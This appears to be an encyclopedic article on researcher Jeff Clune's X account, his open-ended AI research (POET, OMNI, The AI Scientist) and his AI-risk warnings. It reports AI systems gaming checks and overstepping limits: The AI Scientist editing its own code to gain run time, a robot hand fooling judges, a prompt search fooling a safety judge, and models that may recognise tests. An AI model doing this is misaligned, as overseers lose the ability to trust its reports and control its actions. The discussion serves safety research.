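# Jeff Clune's X account on open-ended AI, automated science and AI risk

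## The account, its author and the idea of AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune is a professor of computer science at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver. He works on algorithms that keep inventing new problems and solving them, much as evolution keeps producing new species, and on using such algorithms to build artificial intelligence that improves itself. He posts about this work on X, formerly Twitter, as @jeffclune. He also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a warning about advanced AI that the journal Science published in 2024. Whether his research is consistent with his warnings depends largely on what the research involves, and most of it goes back to one long paper from 2019.

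### Career and account

Clune studied philosophy before completing a PhD in computer science at Michigan State University in 2010. His CV lists a professorship at the University of Wyoming from 2013 to 2019, which overlapped with work in industry. He helped lead a start-up, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought. The start-up's team then created Uber AI Labs, where Clune was a senior research manager from 2017 to 2019. He led a research team at OpenAI from 2020 to 2022, joined UBC in 2021 and became a full professor there in 2024. Since 2022 he has also held a research chair at the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. He advised LawZero, an AI safety non-profit, in 2025 and 2026, and in January 2026 he co-founded Recursive, a company building AI that improves itself.

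Clune's X profile now lists Recursive, UBC and the Vector Institute. He was previously an adviser to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, a role he announced on X on 23 February 2023 and that ended in 2025. Older descriptions of the account that present him as a DeepMind adviser are out of date.

The account dates from July 2010, and in June 2026 it had 4,230 posts and about 32,400 followers. Clune recommends it on his website as the best way to keep up with his group's research. Readers without an X account can see only a small part of it. The public copy from June 2026 contains 14 posts written between 2018 and 2026. They are not in date order, so they are probably a selection of popular posts and a poor sample of the rest. Seven present research and four announce a change of job. In the most viewed of the 14, from 18 September 2025, Clune recalled the excitement at OpenAI about four years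 earlier over a video model that could make a blurry ping-pong ball bounce realistically for more than a second, and asked whether anyone still thought AI was hitting a wall.

Clune's four posts about jobs all mention AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs), a project he has kept through several changes of employer. On 3 January 2020, his last day at Uber, he listed "AI-GAs" among the work he was proud of. Three days later he wrote that he had joined OpenAI to lead "a large-scale effort into AI-generating Algorithms research". Heaven (2021), in *Getting AI to create itself*, reports that OpenAI hired most of his old Uber team a few months after he arrived. Clune named the same subject in his February 2023 post about DeepMind and in his 13 May 2026 post about Recursive, which he has pinned to the top of his profile.

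### Two routes to general AI

The project is based on open-endedness, the property of a process that keeps producing new and interesting things without a fixed goal. Evolution is the usual example. In *New Vector Faculty Member Jeff Clune's quest to create open-ended AI systems*, Clune told Gormely (2022) that evolution has been "innovating endlessly for 3.5 billion years" and that he wanted to recreate such a process inside a computer. In ordinary machine learning, by contrast, a researcher chooses a problem, an algorithm gets better at it, and the work ends once the score is good enough.

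Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, have since formally defined open-endedness by two conditions, novelty and learnability, both relative to an observer. Roughly, the observer cannot foresee what the system will produce next, but gets better at making sense of it by studying what came before. Random static on a screen is not learnable, because watching it does not help anyone predict it.

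Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, asked how a process of this kind might produce general AI, by which he meant roughly AI as smart as humans or smarter. He argued that most of the field was following a "manual" route without spelling out where it led. On this route, researchers first discover the components of intelligence one at a time, such as a better kind of memory, a better way to explore or a better training rule, and then somebody has to combine them. His own partial list has nearly sixty components. Clune thought people underrated the second phase. Components interact, so a version that works well with some parts may fail with others, and debugging a machine with dozens of opaque learned modules would be very hard. Combining the components might also take one huge team working for years, on the scale of the Apollo programme, whereas science mostly rewards small teams that publish often.

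Clune's alternative was an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which starts simple and learns to produce general AI by itself. It needs what he called three pillars.

1. **Learning the architecture.** The architecture of a neural network is its wiring plan. Instead of drawing it by hand, a search algorithm can try many plans and keep those that learn best. By 2019 such searches had already beaten human designs on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.
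2. **Learning the learning algorithm.** This is meta-learning, or learning how to learn. An outer training loop runs a network through many tasks and rewards it for picking up new ones quickly. One family of methods looks for starting weights (the numbers that fix a network's behaviour) from which ordinary training needs only a few steps. Another trains a network with an internal memory until the activity inside it works as a learning algorithm in its own right.
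3. **Generating the training environments.** The algorithm also invents the tasks, and the order in which a learner meets them.

Clune considered the generation of environments the least studied of the three and probably the hardest. He thought it hopeless, for so distant a goal, to define intelligence, measure it, and reward environments that raise the score. Nobody agrees on the definition, and even a perfect test would give no guidance early on, just as an IQ test could not be used to select among bacteria because they would all score zero. Rewarding a score can also lead research away from the goal. The microwave oven came out of research on radar, and a funder who had paid engineers only for heating food faster would not have got there. Letting programs compete against each other does not solve the problem either, because the rules of the game stay fixed, so an agent could play Go against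 itself forever without learning to write poetry.

Clune preferred an open-ended generator that produces an expanding range of challenges together with their solutions, and he expected general AI to appear among the solutions. Open-endedness and AI-generating algorithms are separate ideas, because an AI-generating algorithm could stop once it had passed a test of human-level intelligence, and an open-ended algorithm could compose new music forever without producing a mind.

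Clune thought the automated route would more likely than not get there first, though he stressed that he was very unsure. He relied heavily on the history of the field. Computer vision researchers spent years designing by hand the features a program should look for, such as edges and textures, but around 2012 networks that learned everything from data overtook these hand-designed systems. He expected the same to happen to the design of learning systems themselves. He also argued that simple methods that can absorb more computing power tend to win in the long run, and that small teams can start on an AI-GA now, without waiting for someone to find all the components. He cited evolution, a very simple algorithm that produced human minds, as proof that the approach can work.

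The obvious objection to an AI-GA is the amount of computation it would need. Evolution had a planet and billions of years, and Clune conceded that the necessary computing power did not yet exist, which gave the manual route an advantage. He replied that nobody has to copy evolution in full. Researchers can work out what role environments played in it and build an efficient abstraction, which he predicted would reduce the computation needed by orders of magnitude, while computing power keeps growing. Clune presented this as a bet, and the paper does not estimate how much computation an AI-GA would need, with or without those savings. Evolution proves that such a process can produce intelligence, but not that people could get enough computing power to repeat it. It also doesn't show how likely the process is to succeed, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where it did.

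Clune argued that even someone who gave the automated route only a 1 to 5 per cent chance of arriving first should want the same share of research money to go to it, assuming the benefits outweigh the risks. He believed they did, although he judged this the more dangerous route.

### POET: a program that sets its own problems

The first serious attempt at generating environments came slightly before the paper. On 8 January 2019 Clune introduced POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer) on X as a system that "generates its own increasingly complex, diverse training environments & solves them". In *POET*, the announcement on Uber's website, Wang, Stanley and Clune (2019) explained that the lab was interested because machine learning depends on data, and an algorithm that makes its own training data need never run out.

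In a crude two-dimensional simulation, a two-legged robot has to cross an obstacle course from left to right without falling over. A small neural network controls its hips and knees. For each course, a few numbers specify the width of the gaps, the height of the stumps, the height and number of the steps, and the roughness of the ground. The robot earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved when the robot reaches the end with at least 230 points. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) describe a program that begins with one flat course and one untrained robot, then repeats four operations.

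1. **Mutate.** POET takes courses whose own walker already scores 200 or more, copies them, and changes the copies at random. A gap may become a little wider or a stump a little taller.
2. **Filter.** It tries a walker on each new course and discards the course if the score is below 50 (too hard for now) or above 300 (too easy to teach anything). Among the survivors it gives priority to courses unlike those it has seen. In the main experiments it kept 20 courses active at a time and retired the oldest to make room.
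3. **Train.** Each walker practises on its own course.
4. **Transfer.** At intervals POET tests the walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

For the training step POET uses a method called evolution strategies. It makes n slightly altered copies of the walker's network, scores each one, and shifts the original towards the alterations that scored well:

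new θ = θ + α · (1/(nσ)) · Σ E(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

Here θ is the network's weights, E is the score on the course, εᵢ is the i-th random alteration, σ is the size of the alterations and α is the size of the step. In these experiments n was 512. The formula is not specific to POET, so the same method can be used to train a new walker directly on a hard course that POET generated and solved, which allows a clean comparison.

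Wang and colleagues did that five times per course. The best fresh walker scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with very rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps, all far below the 230 that POET's walkers exceeded. The fresh walkers had learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stand still until time ran out, which avoided the penalty for falling.

To test whether those walkers only needed a gentler start, the team trained others on courses that grew steadily harder until they matched the target, with as much training as POET had used to reach it. This often worked at the easiest of three difficulty levels but failed at the two harder ones.

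A straight sequence has no detours. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along half-kneeling. That worked well enough there, and it never stood up even when the researchers trained it on the flat course for another 3,000 rounds without transfers. But POET had also copied this walker to a new course with small stumps, where kneeling made it stumble, and there it learned to stand and jump. POET then transferred the upright walker back to the flat course. After equal amounts of training, the kneeling gait scored 309 and the upright one 349. POET tested visiting walkers on a course roughly 19,000 times, and about half the time one of them replaced the walker already there. When the team switched transfers off, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest class.

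The researchers picked the test courses from those POET had already solved, so POET could not lose the comparison. They are open about this, and it is hard to see how else to grade a program that chooses its own goals. The results therefore show that POET can solve courses that direct training cannot, but not that it could solve a course someone had chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues say that POET offers no guarantee of doing so.

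"Endlessly", in the paper's title, is also more of a hope than a finding. Each of the three main runs took about ten days on 256 processor cores, and a world with five kinds of obstacle eventually stops producing new challenges. Clune complained of the same limit in the AI-GA paper, saying that POET could never produce a door, a swimming pool or a game of chess. He wanted a way of describing environments that could express any possible environment, a property he called "Darwin Complete". *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up by an overlapping team, describes the original as still struggling with the field's old problem of balancing creativity with optimisation.

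### OMNI and the problem of what is interesting

In a richer world, if a generator can produce any task at all, nearly all of its tasks will be worthless. POET's filter removes tasks that are too hard or too easy, but a task can be of the right difficulty and still be pointless. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that endlessly learns to lay out the silverware in slightly different arrangements. Each arrangement is new and learnable, so a formula that rewards novelty or learning will keep rewarding the robot for this.

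Researchers had tried many such formulas, and Zhang and colleagues argue that all of them fail in the same way. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An agent rewarded for being different finds differences that do not matter. Clune had left the question open in 2019. His best suggestion was to favour environments in which the agent makes progress and earlier skills speed up learning, but he did not expect this to simply work.

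OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) uses a foundation model to judge what is interesting instead of relying on a definition. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that can be used for many tasks. People can often tell what is interesting without being able to say why, but they have written a great deal about what excites and bores them, and the model was trained on much of that writing.

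OMNI first measures the agent's progress on each task by comparing two running averages of its success, one that changes quickly and one that changes slowly. It adjusts the averages to give more attention to tasks the agent rarely completes, and gives the agent more practice on tasks where it is making more progress. Then a language model, GPT-3 in the first experiment, receives a description of the world, some worked examples of the judgement required, and a list of what the agent already does well, and labels the other tasks interesting or boring. OMNI multiplies a boring task's chance of selection by 0.001, which almost eliminates it.

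The first test used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The team mixed 15 real tasks, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, with 90 boring ones and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. The boring tasks were repeats with a number attached, such as "collect 7 wood". A second test used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks written as short instructions. The researchers counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least a fifth of the time, and ran every method ten times. The table gives the median number of tasks learned.

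| How the system chose tasks | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| By learning progress and GPT-3 or GPT-4 (OMNI) | 82 | 14 | 8 |

Most of the gain over choosing tasks at random in Crafter comes from tracking progress, which is an older idea. The language model's contribution is clearest in the middle column, where it raises the number of worthwhile tasks the agent learned from 9 to 14 out of 15. The agent also learned more of the boring tasks even though it hardly practised them, presumably because an agent that can collect wood once can also do it seven times.

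Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference between the judge and an "oracle" given the right labels. But they had written those labels themselves, and the distinction was easy to make. Noticing that "collect 7 wood" adds little to "collect wood" takes some common sense but not much taste. The result held with other kinds of filler, such as the same task in different words, but these are about as easy to spot.

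A third experiment, in a simulated kitchen called AI2-THOR, came closer to the original ambition. GPT-4 proposed new tasks, such as slicing a potato with a knife, instead of choosing from a list, and it wrote the code that checks whether the agent has done them. The agent learned more tasks this way than with either of the two control methods, but those were weak comparisons because they drew tasks at random, and most of the tasks were too hard to learn.

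OMNI also changed the character of the project. The AI-GA paper had proposed an algorithm that would rely as little as possible on human design, but OMNI relied crucially on a language model full of human opinions. Clune had allowed for something like this in 2019, when he suggested giving the environment generator access to the Internet to speed things up and keep its inventions relevant to people. The model's judgments of what is worth doing come from what people have already written, so they may be a poor guide to an idea that nobody has had. This limitation hardly matters in a kitchen, but it matters more in research, where Clune and his colleagues began using language models to generate ideas in 2024, in a system called The AI Scientist.

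## What Clune has said about AI risk, 2018 to 2026

Clune was interested in how AI goes wrong before the AI-GA paper. On 13 March 2018 he posted a clip on X of a six-legged robot that had learned to walk without its feet touching the ground. He called it his favourite example of "when AI surprised us, the scientists wielding it".

The clip came from research on robots that cope with damage. Clune and three colleagues wanted a robot with a broken leg to find a new way of walking in under two minutes, so they first used a simulator to build a large collection of gaits. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) explains that the algorithm, MAP-Elites, looked for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each of the six feet touched the ground. In one combination, none of the feet ever touched it. The team assumed that no such gait was possible,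 but the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. In a podcast interview, Software Engineering Daily's *Digital Evolution* (2018), Clune said that they had almost left this combination out. When the first author saw a result there, he thought a bug had ruined weeks of experiments.

### Getting what you asked for

Researchers in the field had told each other such stories for years but rarely published them, because scientific papers describe the experiment that finally worked. Clune, Joel Lehman and Dusan Misevic asked researchers to submit their stories and chose 27 from more than 90 submissions.

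Many of the stories are about scores that didn't measure what the researchers wanted. One team looking for a program to sort lists scored candidates by how few items were out of order. The algorithm found a program that returned an empty list, in which nothing is out of order. Another team wanted simulated creatures that could move, but got tall ones that fell over.

The collection began with a story from Clune's doctoral supervisor, who wanted to study evolution without helpful mutations. He tested each new digital organism and threw it out if it did better than its parent. The population improved anyway, because the organisms had evolved to do badly under test conditions and perform at full strength everywhere else.

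In each case an optimiser (an algorithm that searches for whatever scores highest) satisfied the stated goal but not the intended one. Clune told Software Engineering Daily that this happened almost daily in his field. An optimiser can do this without malice or understanding. The organisms that did well on the test left no descendants, so selection favoured those that did badly.

The elbow-walking robot is a slightly odd example of this problem, because Lehman and colleagues counted its gait among the legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations, and it might be useful to a robot with six damaged feet. But the same kind of search produced both the elbow gait and the empty list, and both scored well. Somebody had to look at the results to see that only the empty list exploited a loophole.

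When the interviewer raised AI safety, one of the three organisers said that people should expect to specify a goal wrongly the first time. He said they should therefore never start such a process assuming they have got everything right if an error would be catastrophic, and that they should run it in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where failures cannot hurt anyone. The transcript attributes this answer to Lehman, but the next speaker credits Clune.

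### The dangers of AI-generating algorithms

A year later, in the AI-GA paper, Clune raised the same worry about his own programme. He wrote that the project is "by definition, attempting to create a runaway process" that ends in intelligence superior to our own, and he gave several reasons why it might be more dangerous than building AI piece by piece.

This approach could succeed suddenly, because a researcher might add the last necessary ingredient to a system that had never done much of interest and realize only afterwards that it was the last. Clune considered this unlikely to happen soon and expected to see signs of progress first. But he thought the science-fiction story of a scientist who starts an experiment, goes to bed and wakes up to find a new mind was far more plausible with this approach than with the manual one.

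The resulting AI might also have bad values. People who generate a mind have less control over it than people who assemble one, and a simulated world full of competition could favour violence and deception, as nature often has. If fierce competition were also the fastest method, or if people believed it was, some organisations would have a reason to use it despite the risk. Finally, people might not understand the AI when it mattered most. Clune conceded that ordinary neural networks were already so opaque that this difference might not matter.

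He was also concerned that an algorithm that imitates evolution might create agents that suffer, since the evolution of human intelligence involved an enormous amount of animal suffering. Clune wrote that raising such possibilities was risky for his career. He compared them to an asteroid with a 1 per cent chance of ending civilisation, which people would be foolish not to discuss. He did not offer the 1 per cent as an estimate of the risk from AI.

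Clune gave three reasons for publishing a paper that encourages people to work on this. He said technology has done more good than harm on balance, though he acknowledged that this one could be an exception. He also thought society would prepare better if it knew about the route, and he found it hard to imagine people not taking the fastest path to general AI. He said some very intelligent people had disagreed with his decision to publish.

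If the technology is inevitable, that is a good reason to prepare for it but a weaker reason to spend more on AI-GA research, which the paper also recommends. The extra money mainly makes the technology arrive sooner, leaving less time for the safety research that Clune considered essential. His partial answer was that AI-GA researchers should do safety research as well as advance the field.

### Creativity against control

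Clune did some of that work with two colleagues from Uber. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020), the three ask whether the products of an open-ended search can be kept safe, and if so how.

Ecoffet and colleagues start from the premise that the designer of an open-ended search decides little. Someone who wants an accurate image classifier can reward accuracy, but someone who hopes that an open-ended search will produce general intelligence has to guess which conditions might bring it about and reward something else, such as survival in a simulated world. They compare the designer of an open-ended search to the regulator of an economy.

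They distinguish between what the designer wants (which includes not hurting anyone), what the algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. The algorithm can reward something other than what the designer wants, and the agents can pursue something other than what the algorithm rewards. Evolution, for example, rewards survival and reproduction, but people do not spend their lives maximising their number of descendants. They have drives such as hunger, which served reproduction well when food was scarce. In rich countries today, according to the paper, obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does.

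The other main premise is that an open-ended search is a complex system, in which a small change at the start can have large and unforeseeable effects later. That makes it hard to predict what a safety measure will do. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of the cane toad, which people released in Australia to control a pest. The toads did great ecological damage and had no effect on the pest. The people who released them could not control how they would interact with the other species there, and a designer who adjusts the incentives of an open-ended search has much the same problem.

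Tighter control might help, but it could also limit discovery. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies trying to develop a technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share all their findings. In the other, a central agency assigns the topics and restricts what scientists may tell each other. The free society will probably discover more, including better weapons, and the controlled one may discover very little.

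This illustrates the tension but doesn't prove that it is unavoidable. Real institutions often find something in between, and the paper mentions computer security researchers, who try to responsibly disclose the flaws they find. It also gives contrary evidence that the products of an open-ended process can sometimes be easy to shape afterwards. Wolves did not evolve to be pets, but people bred them into dogs, and breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations.

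The most unusual part of the paper concerns the gap between what a search rewards and the goals of the agents it produces. Safety researchers usually treat this gap as a failure. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that love, justice and intellectual life would mostly disappear if people pursued only reproduction, so nearly everything of moral worth exists because humans developed goals beyond those evolution rewarded. A designer might therefore want AI agents to develop goals beyond those the search rewards.

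But the humans who judge that this turned out well are the ones who outgrew their original aims. An AI's designer would be in evolution's place, with no assurance that the agents' new aims would leave room for the designer. The paper acknowledges this problem and says that safety may depend on whether the agents come to respect the moral worth of humans. That is more likely if some moral claims are objectively true and a capable reasoner would discover them.

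Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations and mostly propose experiments. They suggest stopping an open-ended search partway, continuing it several times from that point with different random numbers, and measuring how far the results diverge. They also suggest having a search find as many different behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes a robot into a wall. This is hard because a search normally learns which behaviours are bad by trying them.

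### Signatures and public warnings

In May 2023 Clune signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center lists him among the AI scientists who signed, with his positions at UBC and the Vector Institute.

The statement includes no probability of extinction, no explanation of how it might happen, and no call to stop any research. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it. Clune's signature therefore shows that he took the risk seriously in 2023, but not how likely he thought it was or what he thought AI developers should give up.

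Clune co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) with Bengio, Hinton and others, and *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024. Clune and his co-authors warn that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems that pursue unintended goals, and they include human extinction among the possible results. They call on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also want governments to be ready to license exceptionally capable systems and to halt development if worrying abilities appear.

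Yoshua Bengio, the article's first author, later founded LawZero, the non-profit that Clune advised. LawZero is trying to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, which is very different from Clune's idea of AI that decides for itself what to invent.

The X account adds little to this. Clune's known views on extinction come mainly from papers and a signature. None of the 14 posts in the public copy mentions extinction, though they are a poor sample. Two mention safety, both as a feature of something Clune was announcing. One is the pinned post about Recursive. In the other, from 2 June 2023, Clune introduced Thought Cloning, a method that trains an agent to imitate what people think aloud as well as what they do, and listed safety among its advantages. If an agent puts its plans into words, a person may be able to read them and step in.

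### A challenge from safety researchers

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper that first appeared in 2025, argue that open-ended AI has dangers of its own and that researchers must deal with them before anyone deploys it on a large scale. They begin with the two conditions set by Hughes and colleagues, novelty and learnability, and write the novelty condition as follows:

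for all t < t′ there is a t* > t′ such that E[L(Mₜ, Aₜ′)] < E[L(Mₜ, Aₜ*)]

Here Mₜ is what an observer has learned by time t, A is what the system produces at a given time, and L is the error in the observer's prediction. The formula means that if the observer stops learning now, the system will always later produce something the observer is worse at predicting. Sheth and colleagues conclude that passing a safety test today does not guarantee that later outputs will be safe.

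The formula shows that surprises will come, but not that they will be harmful. An algorithm that composed new music forever would satisfy it without harming anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that a loss of alignment with human values does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. The formula also describes an observer who has stopped learning, while under the learnability condition an observer who keeps watching will predict better. So the argument is strongest against testing a system once and then leaving it alone, especially if the system can act in the world. Sheth and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring, limits on real-world actions, and overseers that adapt as the system changes.

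They also claim that nobody can maximise speed, novelty and safety together, because improving any two makes the third worse. They support this with examples rather than deriving it from the definition. The claim is plausible as a rule of thumb, but a better safety method could presumably improve one without harming the others.

Sheth and colleagues write that earlier work, including the 2020 paper, "briefly raised" safety concerns. This understates the 2020 paper, which is entirely about safety and which they themselves cite for the tension between creativity and control. In it, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman had already discussed unpredictable results, agents whose goals drift from their incentives, and the difficulty of understanding a network that no human designed.

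They had not produced a solution, and Clune's later papers offer only parts of one. Sheth and colleagues cite Thought Cloning as a step towards agents whose reasoning people can inspect. They are more critical of OMNI, because what a model rates as interesting may not match human values. Clune's papers are good evidence that open-ended AI researchers did not ignore safety, but they do little to show that anyone yet knows how to keep an open-ended system safe as it changes.

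### AI Finds A Way

In August 2026 Clune returned to collecting anecdotes with *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection. It presents 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented. Clune is the last-named author, and Lehman is a co-author. The paper mostly covers surprises that came up while researchers were working on something else, rather than experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour.

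Several of the stories resemble those from 2018. A program learning to play *Pokémon Red* earned points for seeing new images, so it stayed in the first town and watched the animated flowers and water. Another program learned to control the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. No one had thought to tell it not to damage the reactor, and it succeeded by using magnetic coils meant for a different purpose. The physicists were impressed but asked the team not to do it again because the strain could break the machine.

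The cases that matter most for safety are those in which the optimiser's output fooled the person or model checking it. In one, people watched videos of a robot hand and judged whether it had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. In another, researchers used MAP-Elites to search for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers, with a second model as the judge. The search found prompts that led the judge to mistakenly mark safe answers as unsafe. The collection also includes The AI Scientist, which edited its own code to give its experiments more time.

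There is also a recent parallel to the organisms that did badly on purpose. In 2024 Anthropic hid an out-of-place sentence about pizza toppings in a pile of documents and asked its model Claude 3 Opus a question whose answer appeared only in that sentence. The model found the sentence and added that someone might have put it there to test whether it was paying attention. It did nothing wrong, but a model that can recognise a test may behave differently when nobody is testing it. Reading a model's written reasoning may not reveal whether it does, because, as Dharna and colleagues point out, it is an open question whether that reasoning can be trusted. They cite Thought Cloning in the same passage, and this doubt weakens the safety case for it.

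Dharna and colleagues do not want to eliminate surprise. One of their examples is a program that designed quantum optics experiments. Its creator, Mario Krenn, believed the equipment he let it use could produce at most nine-dimensional entanglement, but the program found a way to reach ten. The discovery led to a new line of research. They say the challenge is to build systems that "transcend our expectations without escaping our intentions".

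They doubt that better-written goals will be enough. Any measure of safety is a score that an optimiser can exploit, and an automated overseer may be fooled or may game its own objective. They expect an arms race between methods of control and ways around them, and they call for defences that keep adapting, independent oversight, regulation, and a public say in which values AI should follow. They write that the worst fears about AI safety could come true if these measures fail, and they cite the Science article for those fears.

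These cases show that the problem occurs with many different methods, and that replacing a simple score with a language model's judgement does not remove it. A collection of striking stories cannot show how common such behaviour is, and it includes only cases that somebody noticed. In many of them the researchers fixed the problem easily, by raising a threshold, taking the coils out of the program's control or changing the judge. But they made each fix after seeing the failure, which works only if people can recover from the first failure.

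## The AI Scientist, 2024 to 2026

The AI Scientist uses language models for nearly every part of machine-learning research, from thinking of a project to reviewing the finished paper, whereas OMNI used one to choose tasks for a simulated agent. Lu, Lu and colleagues introduced the system in *The AI Scientist* (August 2024). They worked at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, and at Oxford, UBC and the Vector Institute. They cited Clune's AI-GA paper among earlier proposals to automate AI research with AI.

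Clune was a senior adviser on the project. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), later published in *Nature*, credits Chris Lu with the original idea and the first working version, and Clune with overall guidance. Six of the paper's eight authors worked or consulted for Sakana AI, which did not pay Clune.

None of the 14 posts in the public copy of Clune's X account is about The AI Scientist. He told Scientific American in 2026 that scientists had mostly used AI for narrow tasks they had already defined, such as working out how proteins fold, and said of The AI Scientist, "We're saying the AI gets to be the scientist."

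### From an idea to a review

The 2024 version starts from a template, a small human-written program that runs a standard experiment in a few minutes. One template trains a tiny language model on the works of Shakespeare. The AI Scientist also receives one or two sample ideas, such as changing the learning rate.

A language model then proposes ideas one at a time and stores them in an archive, which it consults before each new proposal. Each entry contains a description, a plan for the experiments, and the model's own scores for how interesting, new and feasible the idea is. The model also searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, for similar work, and the system discards ideas that look too similar to what has been published.

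Next, the coding assistant Aider edits the template to carry out the plan. If the code crashes or takes too long, Aider receives the error and has up to four more attempts to fix it. It runs up to five rounds of experiments for each idea, taking notes and revising the plan after each one. It then uses the notes to draw the charts and fill in a blank conference paper section by section. It does up to 20 rounds of searches for work to cite.

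Finally, an automated reviewer reads the text. In 2024 the reviewer was GPT-4o, given the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It lists strengths and weaknesses, gives an overall score out of ten, and recommends accepting or rejecting the paper.

In principle, the review goes back into the archive so that later ideas can build on earlier findings. This step would make the process open-ended. But in the 2024 experiments, Lu and colleagues generated ideas without waiting for the reviews because that was faster, and they noticed no loss of quality. The experiments therefore produced many separate papers, and they do not show that the system can pursue research in which one discovery leads to another.

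### A paper on denoising

The paper that Lu and colleagues examine most closely is about diffusion models, which generate images or other data by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. The data in this paper were only points on a flat surface, arranged in shapes such as a dinosaur. In its sixth round of ideas, the system proposed splitting the denoising network into two branches, one for the overall shape and one for fine detail. It rated the idea 9 for interest, 8 for feasibility and 8 for novelty.

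The code it wrote combines the branches like this:

output = w(t) · G(x) + (1 − w(t)) · L(Ux)

Here x is a noisy point, t is the current denoising step, G is the branch for overall shape and L is the branch for detail. U is a layer meant to enlarge the input so that L can capture more detail. The network learns the weight w, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much it relies on each branch at each step. When early results were poor, the system redesigned the part that sets w.

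On the dinosaur, the distance between the generated points and the real ones fell from 0.989 to 0.862, an improvement of 12.8 per cent. On another shape it worsened from 0.090 to 0.093, but the paper reported this as a "3.3% improvement". The paper also named the wrong type of graphics processor, since the system had no information about which one it was using. The main numbers did match the experiment logs.

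The code contained a more serious mistake. U turns two numbers into four, but the program passes only the first two to L, so the detail branch receives no enlarged input. Lu and colleagues suspect that the method works instead because two branches can each handle part of the task, whatever their inputs. The improvement may well be real, but the paper's explanation is probably wrong.

The automated reviewer gave the paper a score of 5 and recommended rejection. Its review criticized the simple data and extra computation and included a question about how the enlargement affected the branch for detail, but it did not identify the bug. Lu and colleagues compared the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not understand why it works.

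### What the 2024 scores were worth

The team tried the system in three areas: diffusion models, small language models, and grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. They tested four language models as the researcher, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the best papers. The table gives Claude's results, with scores from the automated reviewer.

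| Research area | Ideas | Passed the novelty check | Finished papers | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion models | 51 | 49 | 38 | 3.82 | 6 |
| Small language models | 52 | 50 | 20 | 4.05 | 5 |
| Grokking | 51 | 47 | 25 | 3.44 | 5 |

A finished paper cost about $10 to $15, mostly in language model fees. Of the 146 ideas that passed the novelty check, 63 never became papers because their experiments failed.

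The novelty check seems to have been weak. It passed 95 per cent of Sonnet's ideas, and GPT-4o, which also judged its own ideas, passed all 51 it had about grokking. Yet Lu and colleagues found that separate runs, and even different models, often produced very similar ideas.

Clune and his coauthors wrote in the abstract of the AI Scientist paper that the system can produce papers that "exceed the acceptance threshold at a top machine learning conference". The highest score in their tables is 6, which is the threshold they used and roughly the average for an accepted NeurIPS paper. Only the diffusion runs with Sonnet reached it, and the team's own software assigned the scores.

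The team tested the automated reviewer on 500 papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference, in 2022. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of the conference's accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of its rejected papers that the reviewer rejects. A reviewer that rejected everything would score 50 per cent. The automated reviewer scored 65 per cent and human reviewers 66 per cent, although the human figure came from a different conference, where two committees had judged the same papers independently.

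The totals are similar, but the software and the humans made different mistakes. The software accepted 31 per cent of the papers it should have rejected, compared with 17 per cent for humans, and it wrongly rejected fewer good ones. This leniency is a problem if the aim is to show that a machine's papers are good enough. The test also used papers written by people, who rarely invent a table of results, whereas early versions of The AI Scientist sometimes did.

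The system sometimes changed its own run limits, and Lu and colleagues recommended strict sandboxing, with restricted internet access and storage limits.

They also advised readers to treat the generated papers as hints worth following up rather than take them at face value. Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, reached a similar verdict that month in his newsletter, *Import AI 383*, with a headline suggesting that the automated scientist "sort of works".

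### Version 2 and the workshop test

In the first version of the AI Scientist, people had to write a new template for every topic, and each experiment built directly on the one before. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed both restrictions. The new version starts with a general proposal, much like a grant application, and writes all its own code.

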